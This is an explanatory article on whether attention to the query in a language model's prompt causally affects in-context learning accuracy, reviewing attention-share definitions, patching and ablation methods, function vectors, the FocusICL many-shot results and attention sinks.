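# Attention to the query and its causal role in in-context learning

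## What does it mean to say that a model attends to the query?

A language model does in-context learning when it performs a task using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt contains a few worked examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new input, called the query, which the model has to answer in the same way. For example, the prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) lists a dozen sentences, each followed by the label "foo" if it is pleasant or "bar" if it is unpleasant. The model then labels a new sentence correctly, although nothing in its training could have taught it what "foo" and "bar" mean here.

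Attention is the part of the network that brings information from earlier in the prompt to the point where the model produces the next word. It assigns a numerical weight to each token in view. Anyone who can run the model can read these weights, so they are an obvious place to look when something goes wrong. *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) attributes falling accuracy in long prompts to demonstrations that draw attention away from the query. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Both that claim and this disagreement depend on what "attention to the query" means, and the phrase covers several different quantities.

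### The parts of a prompt

A common test task is turning verbs from the present tense to the past. A prompt for it might look like this:

```
swim: swam
make: made
let: let
take:
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, so the shot count is three. The query is "take". The colons and line breaks are separators. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tab and a line break for the same purposes. The final colon is in the last position, and the model's prediction there is its answer, which should be "took". The third demonstration is ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one rule. A person who copied each word would also write "let" after "let".

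Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The query here may be a single token, while an arithmetic problem used as a query can run to a hundred. The last position, here the final colon, comes after the query. When researchers report attention to the query, they usually mean attention from the last position to the query tokens, which in this example is attention from the colon to "take".

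### From attention weights to a head's output

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In gemma-2-2b, a small Google model that Wang and colleagues use for their main results, the vector has 2304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately, and attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. The heads in a layer (eight in gemma-2-2b) work independently, and each adds its result to the residual stream.

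Take one head at the last position. For every position j in view, the head multiplies the residual stream h_j by learned matrices to get a key, k_j = W_K h_j, and a value, v_j = W_V h_j. At the last position it also computes a query vector, q = W_Q h_last. The attention weight on position j is then

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where q·k_j is the dot product of the two vectors, d is their number of dimensions, and the sum runs over all positions up to and including the last. This normalisation, the softmax, makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to one, so a head cannot raise its weight on one token without lowering it on others. Many models also rotate q and k_j by an angle that depends on position, with the effect that distance influences the weight as well as content. The head then forms the weighted sum

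r = Σ_j a_j v_j

and a further matrix, W_O, maps r back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens to move information from is separable from the choice of what to move. Keys and query vectors settle the weights. Values and W_O settle the content. A large a_j therefore means that much of v_j enters the sum, and leaves open what v_j contains.

A query vector is easy to confuse with the query, which is a piece of text, here "take". Each head computes a query vector at every position and uses it to score the keys. At the last position, this vector depends on everything the residual stream there has accumulated, from the demonstrations as well as from "take". Wang and colleagues use this distinction to change the query vectors without changing the text. They run the model on a prompt in which they have replaced either the query or the demonstrations, record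 the query vectors at the last position, and insert them into a run on the original prompt.

The query can also influence the answer by changing where later heads attend. When Gao and Gao replaced the query sentence in Qwen3-4B's prompt with one of the other class, two heads at the last position carried 40 percent of the resulting shift in the model's preference between labels. These two heads acted almost entirely through the query vectors of later heads, since holding those vectors at their original values removed 93 percent of the effect. The query therefore helped determine which demonstration labels received attention. The later heads' attention weights on the query do not measure this influence.

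### The query's attention share

For one head on one prompt, the query's attention share is the sum of the weights on the query tokens, read from a stated position:

s = Σ a_j, summed over the query tokens

A published figure is nearly always an average of many such sums, and several decisions go into it.

The first choice is the reading position. For a one-word answer, the natural choice is the last position of the prompt. In a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, each token the model generates adds a new reading position, and s can differ at each one. The information a head carries also depends on position. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that vectors conveying the task worked mainly when taken from the colon tokens.

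The measurement also depends on the choice of heads and layers. Gemma-2-2b has 208 heads, eight in each of 26 layers, and Wang and colleagues average over only 20 of them, which they picked for their causal effect on the answer. An average over all 208 would include heads that do unrelated work. The criterion for picking heads makes a large difference. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ranked the heads of 12 models in two ways. One ranking used the attention pattern, measured by how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The other used causal effect on in-context learning. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of the two rankings had no head in common.

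Some researchers report the total attention weight on the query, and others report the weight per token. Yuan and colleagues plot the average weight per query token, which falls as the query gets longer even if the total stays the same. For example, a total of 0.20 is 0.20 per token for a one-token query but 0.005 per token for a forty-token query. Wang and colleagues report the total weight on all demonstrations rather than on the query.

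The treatment of the attention sink can matter more than any of this. A sink is a token, usually the first in the prompt, that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve must still attend to something, and in many heads that is the sink. In Gao and Gao's measurements, the heads that most sharply pick out the matching labels put 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the sink in Qwen3-4B and 0.42 to 0.45 in Llama-3.2-3B. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to one would multiply every remaining share by about 1.5 in the first model and by 1.7 to 1.8 in the second. The factor also varies with the prompt. One Qwen head put 0.91 of its attention on the sink when no label in the prompt occurred twice, which gives a factor of 11. A rescaled share can therefore be large even when the head moves almost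 nothing from the rest of the prompt.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) use a ratio of this kind to study how models infer a hidden grid from walks over it. They divide the attention on one group of tokens by the total attention on that group and a second one, leaving out all other tokens, and average the result over heads and samples. They also compute a version that weights each token's attention by the length of its value vector, so that a token with a large attention weight but a very short value vector counts for less.

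The share of attention that a head gives the query depends on how that share is defined. Suppose a head puts 0.40 of its attention on the sink, 0.45 on the demonstrations, 0.12 on a four-token query and 0.03 on the final colon. The query's share is 0.12 of all attention, or 0.03 per token. It rises to 0.20 if the sink is excluded, 0.21 if only the query and demonstrations are counted, and 0.25 if the sink is excluded and the final colon is counted as part of the query. Two papers could correctly report different values for the same head, so comparing them requires knowing which definition each one used.

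### What the share controls

A short derivation shows what a change in s does to a head's output. Suppose that the head can attend only to query tokens and demonstration tokens. The weights on the query tokens sum to s, and those on the demonstrations to 1 − s. Define the attention-weighted mean value of each group:

u_Q = (1/s) Σ a_j v_j, summed over the query tokens

u_D = (1/(1 − s)) Σ a_j v_j, summed over the demonstration tokens

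Splitting r = Σ_j a_j v_j into its two parts and substituting gives

r = s·u_Q + (1 − s)·u_D

Yuan and colleagues derive this identity, using λ for the demonstrations' share, 1 − s. The identity is exact for softmax attention under the stated assumption. If the query's share changes from s to s′ while both means stay fixed, the head's output changes by (s′ − s)(u_Q − u_D). The size of this change depends on both the shift in share and the distance between the means, so changing the share has no effect if the means are equal.

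In practice the means rarely stay fixed. Adding a demonstration to the prompt changes both u_D and s. Attention can also move from one demonstration to another, such as from "let: let" to "make: made". This changes u_D but not s, so measuring s alone misses it.

The identity leaves out any instructions in the prompt, the final separator and the sink. A version that covers everything needs a third term,

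r = s_Q·u_Q + s_D·u_D + s_R·u_R

where R stands for the remaining tokens and the three shares sum to one. Dropping the third term is not always harmless, since Gao and Gao found that the value vector of the sink is not inert in the models they examined. The identity is also a statement about one head at one position. An answer depends on hundreds of such outputs and on the multilayer perceptrons between them, so no algebra leads from s to accuracy. That connection is a matter for experiment.

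### Ablation, patching and injection

Measuring s is an observation. To find out what a model depends on, researchers change part of the input or internal computation and record how the output changes. The size of the change in the output is the causal influence of that part.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation, in the simplest case by setting a head's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to be neutral for the network. Yin and Steinhardt instead replace each head's output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps the network closer to its normal states. Researchers can also cut a connection and leave the heads intact. Wang and colleagues set all attention between different parts of the prompt to zero, e.g. from the third demonstration back to the first, but let the last position attend to everything.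 A fall in accuracy after an ablation is evidence that the intact model needed what the researcher removed. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the model didn't need it, because another component may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup heads" that become active only when others fail, and cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

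Patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a known way and saves the activations. For the past-tense task, the prompts could be the one above and a copy with its outputs shuffled, so that "swim" goes with "made" and "make" with "let". Copying one head's output from the intact run into the shuffled run shows whether that output is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying the head's output from the shuffled run into the intact run shows whether the original output was necessary for that answer.

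Neither result implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If either of two heads can supply the task on its own (an OR gate), restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one does no damage. If the model needs both heads (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the OR pattern in an idealised model, where patching a component can flip a decision even though no single ablation does, and attributes it to redundancy. Patching also detects only the parts of the network that behave differently on the two prompts. Replacing "take" with "give" would locate the parts that distinguish the two verbs, but not the parts that encode the past-tense rule, which do the same thing in both runs.

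Injection adds a vector to the residual stream of a run that lacks some information, and tests whether the vector can supply it. The best-known case is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted as follows. For each task they averaged every head's output at the last position over many prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled outputs and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

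score = p(correct answer, with the head replaced) − p(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

They averaged this score over tasks and prompts and kept the heads with the highest averages, ten in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

Adding a function vector to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with a query and no demonstrations raised accuracy across six tasks, including past tense, antonyms and English to French, from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten demonstrations. Adding the average residual stream of a whole layer, a cruder way to convey the task, brought GPT-J to only 9.5 percent. (A related line of work takes its vectors directly from the residual stream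 and calls them task vectors, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains.) From the last position, the ten selected heads of GPT-J attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "swam" and "made". The share of attention on the query, averaged over function-vector heads, may therefore describe heads that attend mostly to other tokens.

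Wang and colleagues compute a separate function vector for each prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts. They multiply the vector by a scaling factor, inject it into prompts without demonstrations, and count the correct answers. They repeat this over a range of layers and scaling factors, and call the best result the vector's injection accuracy. For gemma-2-2b, they try layers 0 to 9 and factors from 1 to 25. Because it comes from the best setting, injection accuracy measures how well the vector can work under favourable conditions.

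Injection accuracy also differs from the model's accuracy on the original prompt, though the two are easy to confuse. The test prompts have their own queries, so a high score shows that the vector conveys the task, e.g. "give the past tense", but not that the model took in the query in the original prompt. A model could form an excellent function vector from the demonstrations above and still misread "take". If too little attention to the query caused such an error, the error would show up only in answers to the original prompt, not in injection accuracy.

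### Two claims about the share

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence of a correlation between A and B does not settle whether changing A changes B. They add that an intervention supports a claim about the tested conditions, but does not prove that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the result will hold on other inputs.

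The first claim is that the query's share, s, correlates with accuracy. Across prompts or shot counts, a model answers more queries correctly when s is larger. Measuring s and accuracy is enough to test this. The correlation could arise even if s did not influence the answer, because adding demonstrations changes the prompt's length and the content of u_D as well as s.

The second claim is that changing the share, s, changes accuracy. The cleanest test would be to raise or lower s inside the model, holding the prompt, the value vectors and the relative weights within each group fixed, and measure accuracy.

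## Does accuracy fall because more demonstrations draw attention from the query?

Yuan and colleagues claim that a drop in the query's share of attention causes the model to understand the query less well and answer less accurately. When they wrote in 2024, context windows had only recently grown long enough to hold hundreds of demonstrations, and the first results conflicted. More demonstrations had generally helped in the older windows of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. With longer windows, Agarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on six of eleven benchmarks with fewer demonstrations than the maximum they tried. Yuan and colleagues tested the same model on a set of competition mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell with more demonstrations in five of the set's seven subsets.

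### The analogy with finetuning

These drops in accuracy were puzzling because they conflicted with an influential theory. In 2023, Dai and colleagues had shown that in-context learning has the same mathematical form as finetuning, which updates a model's weights on training examples. Finetuned models generally improve with more examples, so under this theory accuracy should also rise with more demonstrations.

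The derivation replaces softmax attention with linear attention, in which the weight on a token is simply q·k_j, with no exponential and no normalisation. The head's sum then splits into two independent parts:

r = Σ_j (q·k_j) v_j = (W_Z + ΔW) q

W_Z = Σ v_j k_jᵀ, summed over the query tokens

ΔW = Σ v_j k_jᵀ, summed over the demonstration tokens

Finetuning changes a layer's weight matrix from W_0 to W_0 + ΔW, and the demonstrations act like such an update. Each new demonstration adds terms to ΔW and leaves W_Z unchanged. In this approximation, no number of demonstrations could weaken the query's contribution to the head's output.

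Yuan and colleagues point out that the approximation removes exactly the part of attention that makes tokens compete. With the softmax back in place, all tokens share one denominator. Write E_Q for the sum of exp(q·k_j/√d) over the query tokens and E_D for the same sum over the demonstration tokens. The demonstrations' share of attention is

λ = E_D / (E_D + E_Q)

Each new demonstration token adds a positive number to E_D, so λ rises and the query's share, 1 − λ, falls. *MateICL* (Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu, 2025) repeats this argument to motivate a method that raises the weights on the query tokens.

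The last step assumes that E_Q stays the same when demonstrations are added. This holds in the first layer, where the query vector at the last position depends only on the token there. In later layers, the query vector also depends on information from the demonstrations that earlier layers passed to that position, so E_Q can grow along with E_D. The softmax therefore makes the demonstrations and the query compete for attention, but how much attention the query loses depends on the trained model.

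### How fast the share should fall

Suppose a prompt has n demonstrations, each as long as the query, and a head attends only to the demonstrations and the query. If all tokens have the same logit (the score q·k_j/√d that goes into the exponential), the query's share of attention is 1/(n + 1). If the query tokens' logits are higher by δ, each query token gets e^δ times as much attention as a demonstration token, and the query's share is e^δ/(e^δ + n).

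| Shot count | Equal logits | Advantage of 2 | Advantage of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 71% | 98% |
| 10 | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 7% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 5% |

A modest preference for the query keeps much of a head's attention on it in a short prompt but not in a long one. To keep half its attention on the query with n demonstrations, a head would need a score advantage of ln n, which is 1.1 at 3 shots, 2.3 at 10 and 4.6 at 100.

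Yuan and colleagues measured the decline in attention to the query in LongChat-7B, an open model with a 32,000-token window. They invented a task, CountA, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. It asks the model to count the letter A among five candidates. The average attention weight per query token fell steadily as the number of demonstrations rose from 5 to 160, which matches the theory's prediction.

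However, the fall was much smaller than equal logits would produce. Yuan and colleagues plot values between about 0.006 and 0.003, so attention to the query roughly halved, whereas the equal-logit share, 1/(n + 1), shrinks 27-fold over the same range. A logit advantage of about 5 for the query would give a halving. A large attention sink would too, because a big fixed term in the denominator makes the query's share less sensitive to the other terms. The average could also hide a few heads in which the query's share collapsed.

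### The blank-space experiment

To test whether the query's falling share of attention lowers accuracy, Yuan and colleagues kept the prompt at 100 demonstrations and added up to 25 blank spaces to the end of each one. Attention per query token fell from roughly 0.0044 to 0.0034, and accuracy on CountA fell from roughly 76 to 71 percent. They reason that because blanks carry no information, the lost attention must have caused the extra errors.

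But blanks also lengthen the prompt, move the demonstrations further from the query, and produce a format that the model has rarely encountered. Later work on long prompts, though not on demonstrations, suggests that such changes can reduce accuracy on their own. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 filler tokens into problems that models could solve without them. In one condition, they masked the filler. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, still fell 21.1 points from a baseline of 62.8 percent, and Mistral-7B's fell 11.8 points from 53.8 percent. Competition for attention cannot explain these losses, because the masked filler received no attention.

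Du and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the length of the input, but Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu had models find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text around the code, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 percent of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy dropped to 48 to 54 percent. Liu's explanation is that masking leaves long gaps in the position numbers, which the model never encountered in training. If so, the experiment by Du and colleagues provides little evidence about length itself, but it still shows that a change in positions can lower accuracy when the filler receives no attention.

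Liu's results also cast doubt on blanks as a neutral filler. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent on MMLU without filler, 57.5 percent when neutral text padded the input to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0 percent when whitespace padded it to the same length. Whitespace may draw more attention than text, or it may lower accuracy in some other way, and Liu reports no attention weights for this comparison. The drop did not appear at 2,048 tokens, and Yuan and colleagues spread their blanks over a hundred short runs, so whitespace may not have had this effect in their experiment. A better test would compare two fillers of equal length and similar format that differ greatly in how much attention they draw.

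Liu's work gives evidence of a link between attention and errors. Across 126,473 trials on five models, attention on the sentence containing the code explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in how much the surrounding text hurt the model's performance, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2 to 8 percent. But this sentence holds the answer and sits earlier in the prompt, so it is more like a useful demonstration than like the query. Most of the harm also came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item. Without them, the losses were small and attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of their variance. Ordinary demonstrations share the query's format without contradicting it, so they resemble this milder case. Liu did not change the attention weights directly, so the link is a correlation.

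### What FocusICL changes

Yuan and colleagues' other evidence is a method, FocusICL, that gives the query more attention without retraining the model. It masks the demonstration tokens with the lowest attention scores. It also splits the demonstrations into batches, and tokens in one batch cannot attend to tokens in another. When the model generates its answer, each head attends to each batch separately, together with the query, and then takes a weighted average of the results.

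The identity from the previous section shows what batching does to the query's share. Let s_B be the query's share within one batch, and suppose it is the same for all of them. Batch i then produces the output

r_i = s_B·u_Q + (1 − s_B)·u_i

where u_i is the mean value of that batch's demonstrations. Averaging over batches mixes the u_i but leaves the coefficient of u_Q at s_B. The query therefore gets the share it would have if the prompt contained only one batch. With equal logits, 80 demonstrations in batches of 8 give it 1/9, or 11 percent, instead of 1/81, or 1.2 percent.

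Yuan and colleagues tested the method on LongChat-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, using five benchmarks and between 80 and 448 demonstrations. Average accuracy was 3.31 points higher than with ordinary prompts containing the same demonstrations. The filter alone added 1.29 points, and batches added another 2.02. The median gain over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 2.35 points, but LongChat gained 12.9 on CountA.

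If FocusICL works by undoing the damage from extra demonstrations, its gains should be about as large as that damage. The early stopping baseline, which uses the shot count that does best on a validation set, gives a rough estimate of the damage. It beat the full set of demonstrations by 0.9 points on average, less than a third of FocusICL's gain. With Vicuna on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, early stopping gained 0.1 points and FocusICL gained 7.8. Most of FocusICL's improvement therefore comes from something other than recovering accuracy lost to a high shot count. Attention to the query might already be too low at the best shot count, or FocusICL might help for reasons unrelated to the query's share of attention. The results for Llama-3 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, are more consistent with the original explanation, since early stopping gained 4.6 points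 and FocusICL 5.3.

One possible reason is that FocusICL renumbers the tokens so that every batch appears to come directly before the query, which removes the long distances found in an ordinary many-shot prompt. Another is that each demonstration can now attend only to earlier ones in its own batch. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, found that such restrictions can sharply reduce accuracy. They let the query attend to about a thousand demonstrations in Llama-2-7B and varied only which blocks of 50 demonstrations could attend to each other. Average accuracy on five classification tasks was 84 percent with no restriction and 82 percent when each block could attend to itself, the first block and the two blocks before it. It fell to 27 percent when each block could attend only to itself and the first block, and to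 9 percent when each could attend only to itself. FocusICL isolates its batches in the same way and still gains accuracy, so the new positions or the extra attention to the query may compensate. Yuan and colleagues report no experiment that changes one of these three factors while holding the others fixed.

They varied the batch size with LongChat and 80 demonstrations on GSM8K. They measured the accuracies in this table, but the shares are calculated assuming equal logits.

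| Batch size | Query's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1% | 11.00% |
| 16 | 6% | 11.45% |
| 8 | 11% | 12.28% |
| 4 | 20% | 10.99% |
| 2 | 33% | 10.46% |

As batch size falls from 80 to 8, accuracy rises with the query's share of attention, as the hypothesis predicts. Below 8, the share keeps rising but accuracy falls, and at 2 accuracy is lower than with no batching. The differences are small (1.28 points is 17 of the 1,319 test problems), though each figure is an average over five runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that demonstrations in very small batches interact too little to convey the task. That is plausible, but it means that batch size affects accuracy in at least two ways, so the initial rise in accuracy cannot be attributed to attention alone.

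A masking experiment on CountA supports a similar conclusion. LongChat's accuracy rose from 79.0 to 85.7 percent when Yuan and colleagues masked the 40 percent of tokens with the lowest attention, but fell to 35.0 percent when they masked a random 40 percent. If the masks covered only demonstration tokens, as they do in FocusICL's filter, both raised the query's share of attention, and the difference in accuracy came from which demonstration tokens remained visible.

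### Accuracy with hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

The hypothesis also has to fit how accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations. At fixed logits, every added demonstration reduces the query's share of attention, and the first ones reduce it most. If the logits are all equal, the first demonstration cuts the share from 100 to 50 percent, while the hundredth cuts it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Yet the first demonstrations usually help most, so accuracy rises over the same range where the query's share falls fastest.

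This pattern appears even in CountA, the task that Yuan and colleagues used to support their hypothesis. LongChat answered about 76 percent of questions correctly with 100 demonstrations and no added blanks, and 79 percent with 448 demonstrations, although attention per query token had fallen further. Vicuna and Llama-3 did best with the maximum number of demonstrations.

Xiao and colleagues later used many more demonstrations, filling 90,000 tokens with between 2,400 and 3,450 of them for five classification tasks with 6 to 151 possible labels. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91 percent accuracy, and accuracy levelled off at about this length. If all logits were equal, the query's share of attention in such a prompt would be about 0.03 percent. Xiao and colleagues also gave the model only the 30 percent of demonstrations most relevant to each query. This should have roughly tripled the query's share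 and improved the average quality of the demonstrations, but accuracy stayed at 91 percent.

In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer altered rules of arithmetic from up to 512 examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose until about 32 examples and then levelled off, with no decline through 512. But GPT-5 writes out its reasoning before it answers and can restate the query near where it needs it, so attention from the last position of the prompt may matter less for it.

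In other studies, the effect of adding demonstrations depends on the task. *AdapShot* (2026) summarises two from 2025. Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving with more demonstrations, especially in tasks with many possible labels. Zou and colleagues distinguished tasks where a model can rely on the demonstrations most similar to the query from tasks where it must learn from all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens in the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 in the second. Dilution depends on the number of tokens and their logits, so it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell with the shorter prompts rather than the longer ones.

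Accuracy can also fall as demonstrations are added because each one differs slightly from the training data and these differences add up. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) describes this in models trained on a synthetic reasoning task, whose accuracy peaked at one demonstration and then fell. When the training and test data were more alike, more demonstrations improved accuracy, and it did not decline after its peak. Extra demonstrations compete with the query for attention in both cases, so dilution alone does not explain why accuracy declined in only one of them.

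### Two opposing effects

According to Yuan and colleagues, demonstrations have two opposing effects. They help the model understand the task and may contain knowledge useful for the query, but they also distract the model from the query. Accuracy rises as long as the benefit is larger and falls once the distraction outweighs it.

This account can fit the early rise, especially if attention can fall somewhat before accuracy suffers. Liu found such a threshold in the retrieval task, where Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until attention on the relevant sentence fell to about 0.35, then got worse quickly. If attention to the query works the same way, the first hundred demonstrations might be harmless while the next hundred reduce accuracy. A plateau would mean that the two effects cancel out or that the threshold lies beyond the longest prompt tested.

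An account that can fit a rise, a plateau and a fall in accuracy needs to predict when each will occur. Yuan and colleagues use their own accuracy curves to predict that weaker models should need more demonstrations to reach peak accuracy, as should tasks whose demonstrations are closely related. LongChat, the weakest of their three models, peaked at a higher number of demonstrations than the others on most benchmarks. On CountA, where the model has to work out the task from many demonstrations together, all three models benefited from more demonstrations than on the other benchmarks.

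Later evidence on the first prediction is mixed. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that proprietary models benefit less from demonstrations than open ones, which is expected if stronger models already know most tasks. But in *MatheMagic*, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 17.4 to 19.4 percent with 8 examples and stayed at 19.4 percent with 64, while GPT-5 kept improving until about 32 examples. A weak model may need more demonstrations for a familiar task, yet be unable to learn an unfamiliar one from any number.

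The distraction is clearest in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Ministral-3-8B on competition mathematics problems with worked solutions as demonstrations. With three randomly chosen demonstrations, the prompts averaged 3,859 tokens and the model solved 68.1 percent of the problems. With three longer demonstrations, retrieved for their similarity to the query, the prompts averaged 11,112 tokens and the model solved 26.5 percent. It gave the answer to one of the demonstrations instead of the query in 64.3 percent of its responses to the longer prompts, compared with 15.1 percent for the shorter prompts. With only one retrieved demonstration, the prompts averaged 3,807 tokens, the model solved 68.5 percent of the problems, and it gave the demonstration's answer in 14.9 percent of its responses.

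Yuan and colleagues describe models that answer the wrong question, and such a model has clearly lost track of the query. Zhang and colleagues did not measure attention, though, and the retrieved demonstrations were longer, harder and more like the query. They tried to separate length from quality in a second experiment by taking a paraphrase of the test problem as an ideal demonstration and repeating it to lengthen the prompt. Accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below its level without demonstrations. They conclude that length alone is enough to cause the decline. But repeated paraphrases of the query compete with it for attention about as directly as any demonstration could, so the result is equally compatible with dilution of attention.

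A model can also mix up items when its attention is in the right place. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models on a task in which a model reads a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. All 15 got worse as N increased. When they missed a match, the heads most important for the task had usually attended to the correct earlier letter. They attended elsewhere in only 16 percent of misses for N = 2, 7 percent for N = 3 and 8 percent for N = 4. When a model reported a false match, however, attention had mostly gone to the misleading letter. Sharpening these heads' attention barely helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters from the model's activations improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Information from the other letters had interfered with the decision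 even when attention was on the right one. In a long prompt, demonstrations could interfere with an answer in the same way while the query keeps its full share of attention.

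## Why can a token get much attention and have little effect?

An attention head multiplies each token's attention weight by that token's value vector. A token with a large weight can therefore have little effect if its value vector is small or if later layers weaken its contribution. For similar reasons, a small weight can have a large effect.

### What the weights multiply

Before a model picks the next token, it gives every candidate a score, also called a logit (a different quantity from the logits inside a head, which compare query vectors with keys). A candidate with a higher score has a higher probability. Take a head that reads from "take" and from the demonstrations in the past-tense prompt, and suppose that its output adds directly to the score of "took". The query gets a share of 0.10, and its mean value u_Q adds 6 to the score per unit of attention. The demonstrations get 0.90,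 and u_D adds 0.5 per unit. Their contributions are

query: 0.10 × 6 = 0.60

demonstrations: 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45

The query contributes more than the demonstrations with a ninth of their attention.

By the two-group identity, changing the query's share from s to s′ changes the score by (s′ − s)(6 − 0.5), where 6 and 0.5 are the two group means. Raising the share from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 0.55, and so does raising it from 0.60 to 0.70, because the effect depends on the size of the change and the difference between the means, not on the starting share. This table shows three heads with identical attention weights and different values.

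| u_Q adds per unit | u_D adds per unit | Total at share 0.10 | Total at share 0.20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.60 | +0.55 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.45 | 4.90 | −0.55 |

In the third head, more attention to the query makes the right answer less likely. Attention weights alone are not enough to distinguish these heads.

A token's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If a researcher masks the demonstrations in the first head, the softmax gives all the attention to the query, and the total score rises from 1.05 to 6. It rises even though the demonstrations contributed positively, because the query contributes more per unit of attention.

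Even a change in the score may not change the answer. Suppose the first head stops attending to the query, which lowers the score of "took" by 0.55. If "took" originally scored 4 higher than the only other candidate, its probability falls from 98 to 97 percent. If it scored 0.3 higher, its probability falls from 57 to 44 percent and the model gives the wrong answer.

### Sinks

The most common example of a token that gets much attention but has little effect is the attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 405B, on a typical prompt, goes to the marker that begins the sequence. The value vectors there tend to be very short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in LLaMA3-8B, after the first layers, the first token's values are much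 shorter than other tokens'. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' query vectors, which is enough to give the first token the highest attention score.

Attending to a sink lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works like an if-else statement. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it and adds a large vector to the residual stream. Otherwise it attends to the sink, the first token, whose value vector is the shortest of all, and adds almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a simple task that also depends on a trigger token, a one-layer softmax model can approach zero error only if it puts nearly all its attention on a sink whenever the trigger is absent. A model with ReLU attention,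 whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the same task without a sink.

A sink that contributes nothing can still matter, because the weight it absorbs would otherwise go elsewhere. If the example above also had a sink with a value of zero that held 0.40 of the attention, moving 0.10 from the sink to the query would raise the score of "took" by 0.60, although the sink's own contribution would be zero before and after. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. For sinks with very short values, setting the value to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but removing the attention to those sinks disrupted those representations. Other sinks in the same networks had values of ordinary length and contributed by adding the same vector to every position.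 The attention maps of the two kinds look alike. Language models may also contain both kinds, since Gao and Gao found that the sink's value had an effect in the models they studied.

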